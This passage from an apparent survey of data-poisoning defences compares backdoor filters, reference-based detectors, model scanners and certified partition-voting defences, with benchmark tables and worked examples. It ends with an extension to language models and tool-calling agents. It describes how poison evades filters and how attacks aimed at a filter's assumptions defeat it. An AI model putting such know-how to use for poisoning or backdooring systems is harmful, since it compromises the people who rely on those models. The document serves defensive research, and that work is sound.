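A good result is weaker evidence, for two reasons. If the filter missed all the poison, none of the removed images contains the trigger. And some attacks use a stronger trigger on test images than in the training data, so a model that doesn't respond to the weaker version may still respond to the stronger one.

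### Looking for a shared pattern

The defender can also inspect a random sample of the removed images, class by class, for a common patch, tint or texture. Suppose 16% of them are poisoned, as in the earlier example of a filter with a 5% false positive rate. A sample of 30 would contain about five poisoned images, with less than a 1% chance of containing none.

But people often don't recognise poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content but correct labels. An inspector who recognises only 14% of the poisoned images has about a 50% chance of finding none in the sample of 30. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the dataset has no subtle triggers.

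A shared pattern could be a photographer's watermark or a natural feature such as a hat, so it doesn't prove poisoning. The defender can paste the pattern onto unrelated images and check whether the model trained on the filtered dataset changes its predictions. If it does, an attacker could use the pattern even if it wasn't planted.

### Planting known triggers

The defender can test the filter on a known trigger by copying the suspect dataset and adding a few hundred poisoned samples of their own. They then repeat the filtering procedure, including the choice of cut-off, and count how many of the planted samples it removes. They can also train a model on the filtered copy and measure the attack success rate of the planted trigger.

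If a filter catches all of 100 planted images, the defender can be 95% confident that it catches at least 97% of images with that trigger under the same conditions. This result doesn't show how well the filter catches images with other triggers. Yang and colleagues' comparison of nine filters shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The table gives some of the filters' true positive rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The poisoning rate was 5% for SSBA and 1% for the other attacks.

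| Filter | BadNets (patch) | Blended (second image) | BPP (reduced colours) | SSBA (varying pattern) | BAAT (clean-label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 100 | 0.2 |
| FLARE | 7.0 | 97.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| AGPD | 70.8 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0 |
| Confusion training | 95.2 | 100 | 0 | 98.2 | 100 |
| SPECTRE | 94.8 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 80.4 | 97.0 |
| SCR | 98.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

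(PSBD measures how predictions shift when random parts of the network are switched off.)

A defender who planted only blended triggers would conclude that all six filters work. Three of them found almost none of the clean-label poison.

The test also has to use the defender's own data. AGPD found 70.8% of the BadNets-poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 99.7% on Tiny ImageNet, both at a poisoning rate of 1%. On CIFAR-100, it found only 1.5%, even though the poisoning rate was 5%.

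The defender should plant one kind of trigger at a time, because filters such as SCR are designed for a single target class. The defender should also vary the number of planted samples, down to the smallest that still creates a working backdoor. Even a long series of tests can't cover every trigger, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a filter that works on all of them.

### Running a different kind of filter

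A second filter is most useful if it relies on a different assumption from the first. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, confusion training found none of the poison in two attacks where SPECTRE found 98.0% and 83.4%. In another, confusion training found 90.8% and SPECTRE found only 37.5%. At least one of the two found more than 83% of the poison in all twelve attacks, although SPECTRE had information that a real defender would lack.

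Filters with similar assumptions tend to fail together. FLARE and an older filter called SCAn both look for separate groups among the representations. In four of the twelve attacks, SCAn couldn't identify the poisoned class and FLARE found at most 7% of the poisoned samples. A defender who ran both might have been reassured by their agreement.

If the second filter flags many new samples, they may be poison that the first filter missed or false positives. The defender can check them the same way as the first group. If both filters flag the same samples, those samples are probably unusual but not necessarily poisoned, since both filters could also flag clean photographs of a rare breed.

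### Comparing samples with clean references

A few verified samples give the defender a more direct comparison. For each suspect image, SCR mixes the representations of its 30 clean references from the same class to match the suspect's representation h as closely as possible. It chooses weights α_j, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to minimise

‖h − Σ α_j h_j‖²,

plus a small penalty that discourages relying on only a few references. The residual is whatever the mixture can't reproduce.

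Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers, and two clean aeroplane images have representations (0, 0) and (4, 0). The best match for a poisoned image at (3, 2) is one quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, which gives (3, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 2). Subtracting the class average, (2, 0), would instead leave (1, 2), which mixes the trigger's effect with an ordinary difference between aeroplanes.

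An unusual clean image can also have a large residual, so SCR searches for a direction in which many residuals in a class are shifted together. It examines only classes where this shift is far larger than in most others. Within those classes, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the shared direction and sets the cut-off using the clean references.

The comparison between classes prevents most false alarms. Without it, the average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%, because the method can find some shared direction even in a clean class. The comparison also limits SCR to attacks with a single target class, because no class would stand out if a trigger affected all of them.

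SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test, across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, nine on CIFAR-100 and nine on Tiny ImageNet. Its average false positive rates on the three datasets were 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. Detection was worse with very few references and improved little beyond about 30 references per class.

Even when the overall false positive rate is low, one class can lose many of its clean images. If the roughly 505 clean images that SCR removed in the BadNets test on CIFAR-10 all came from the target class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images. A defender should therefore check accuracy for each class as well as overall. On CIFAR-10, average target-class accuracy was 92.95% after SCR and 95.26% after removing only the poison, while overall accuracy differed by about a quarter of a point.

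### Adding verified poisoned examples

Inspection sometimes reveals a few samples that are definitely poisoned. Han and colleagues' filter, SAGE, uses these along with clean samples. On CIFAR-10, its reference set has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, plus two poisoned ones.

This is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE trains a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. It then scores a suspect image i by its similarity to the references:

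score = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where g_j is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest references. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned references and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned reference then counts about 20 times as much as a clean one, and the score is about 0.67.

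Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks. Three of them use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. In each of these tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, removed at most 2% of the data, and left attack success at 5% or less.

SAGE was less effective against the four backdoor attacks, lowering attack success from between 89.7% and 93.8% to 13.1%, 27.2%, 34.0% and 46.2%. The other filters also had problems. FLARE reduced attack success to about 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, compared with at least 92.8% for SAGE.

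The two poisoned references are also hard to find. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a person who recognised every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two, or about 1,400 at the 14% recognition rate above. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning a dataset after someone has found poison than to deciding whether there is any.

### When the reference set is wrong

If a poisoned image is among the clean references, SCR can miss other poisoned images. In the two-number example, if someone had wrongly verified an image at (3, 2) as clean, SCR could reproduce the suspect image exactly, leaving a residual of zero.

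Han and colleagues cite a study of five defences that rely on clean reference sets. All five deteriorated sharply when less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned, and a single poisoned image among 100 made one detector worse than random guessing. Han and colleagues haven't tested SAGE with poisoned samples in its reference set.

The references also have to cover the normal variety of the data. When Han and colleagues chose clean references at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 before. It also needed about five poisoned references instead of two to find the same amount of poison.

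### Scanning the retrained model

The defender can also scan the new model for a backdoor. For each class, many scanners search for an input that pushes the model as strongly as possible towards that class, and flag the class if the push is unusually strong. But a clean class with distinctive features can produce a strong push too.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, reduce this problem by making the scanner avoid a class's normal features. Their method, CSO, learns these features from a few clean images per class, usually ten, and penalises inputs that resemble those features.

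In a simple linear model, suppose a clean class has weights (3, 0) and the target class has weights (2, 2), where the first weight is for normal features and the second is for the trigger. An input of length 1 can raise the clean class's score by up to 3 and the target class's by up to about 2.8, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the input can't include normal features, the largest increases are 0 and 2, and the target class stands out.

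Yang, Miller and Kesidis chose roughly the lowest poisoning rates that gave about 90% attack success. The scanner UNICORN, which had originally detected 95% of BadNets backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%, detected 54% at 0.1%. The detection rate of another scanner, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%. The 72% is misleading because BTI-DBF also flagged every clean model with the same setting.

They then raised the rate to 10% for four attacks. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each scanner detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class. MMBD is an existing scanner, and MMBD-CSO is the version that avoids normal features.

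| Attack | Lower rate | MMBD, lower rate / 10% | MMBD-CSO, lower rate / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90 / 98 | 88 / 96 |
| Input-Aware | 5% | 76 / 88 | 84 / 96 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30 / 78 | 76 / 100 |
| BPP | 1% | 0 / 66 | 36 / 88 |

Each percentage comes from five scans of each of ten models, so small differences mean little. MMBD-CSO wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 4% of scans.

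How much poison a filter finds also depends on the test. On CIFAR-10, FLARE found all the BadNets poison in Hou and colleagues' tests, where the poisoning rate was 10%, but only 7% of it in Yang and colleagues' tests of SCR, where the rate was 1%. The two groups' set-ups may have differed in other ways too.

Any poison that remains after filtering makes up a small share of the data, so a clean scan is least reliable when the defender wants to use it.

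CSO depends less on perfect references than the filters above do. When the researchers mislabelled 30% of the clean images, detection of one kind of BadNets backdoor fell only from 96% to 90%. Blurring the images or changing their colours made almost no difference. But the mislabelled images contained no trigger, so this doesn't show that CSO would tolerate poisoned references.

### Testing against an informed attacker

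Most published tests use attacks that weren't designed to evade the new filter. A test against an informed attacker should assume the attacker knows the filter's method, its usual settings and the assumption behind it, but it doesn't need to assume the attacker knows which reference samples the defender will choose. The test should cover several poisoning rates and give the worst result as well as the average.

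It also has to measure attack success without the filter, because a missed attack matters only if the poison still works. For example, the change that hid one attack from TraceGuard also made the attack mostly ineffective.

Testing a new filter on an attack designed against older filters isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tested nine filters on Adap-Blend, which violates the latent separability assumption. SCR found at least 98.6% of the poison on all three datasets, and AGPD found at least 94.2%, although it also flagged a third of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE found between 17.2% and 83.4%, and FLARE never found more than 1%. The result shows that SCR doesn't need that assumption, but an attacker who knew about SCR would target a different assumption.

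Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested MMBD-CSO against an attack that violates MMBD-CSO's assumption by giving the trigger features of the target class. It detected 100% of the attacks that used weaker versions of the trigger and 90% of those that used the strongest. It did worse against two other attacks that make poisoned and clean representations more alike. It detected these 40% and 60% of the time, while MMBD detected them 0% and 4% of the time. Han and colleagues discuss attackers who know about SAGE but leave experiments with such attackers for future work.

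### Voting when the checks are inconclusive

If none of these checks is convincing, the defender can limit the effect of a few poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. The models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part by its content alone, so adding or removing a sample can change only one model and therefore only one vote.

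If n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, no attacker can change the result by adding or removing at most

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

samples, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (The full formula checks every other class in case a tie matters.) Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "horse" and 11 vote "deer", which would win a tie. The certificate is then (30 − 11 − 1)/2 = 9. Changing nine votes from "horse" to "deer" gives 21 to 20, so "horse" still wins.

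An altered image counts as two changes because the attacker removes the original and adds a new version. A certificate of nine therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

Splitting the training data into more parts allows larger certificates but leaves each model less data to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

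| Dataset | Parts | Median certificate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |

On CIFAR-10, a drop to about 70% accuracy is a large loss in exchange for protection against nine samples out of 50,000. The certificate is more useful after a filter has removed most of the poison. If at most nine poisoned images remain, any prediction with a certificate of nine is the same as if the model had been trained only on the remaining clean images, but the defender still has to estimate how many poisoned images remain.

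The guarantee that the poison didn't change the answer also doesn't help if the trigger would fool models trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explicitly assumes that triggers don't fool such models, but natural triggers such as the tennis ball do.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the voting by adding a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes. This increases the winner's lead and therefore the certificate. There may be little room for further improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns as much as possible from its part.

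Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe partitioning as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. They calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, whereas the original certificate assumes that one bad sample can change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation gave a median certificate up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 parts without it. But the method covers only changed labels, so it gives no guarantee when an attacker also adds a trigger to the images.

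*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the approach to language models, which vote on each token. It also certifies that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful output, which usually takes more changes than altering the output at all. Suppose 45 models choose the amount in a bank transfer, and 30 vote for $100, 12 for $200 and 3 for $900. Nine changed votes could tie $200 with $100, but making $900 win would take 14.

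The certificates for models that call software tools cover changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In separate tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is slower responses, because every model in the ensemble has to process each request. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees.
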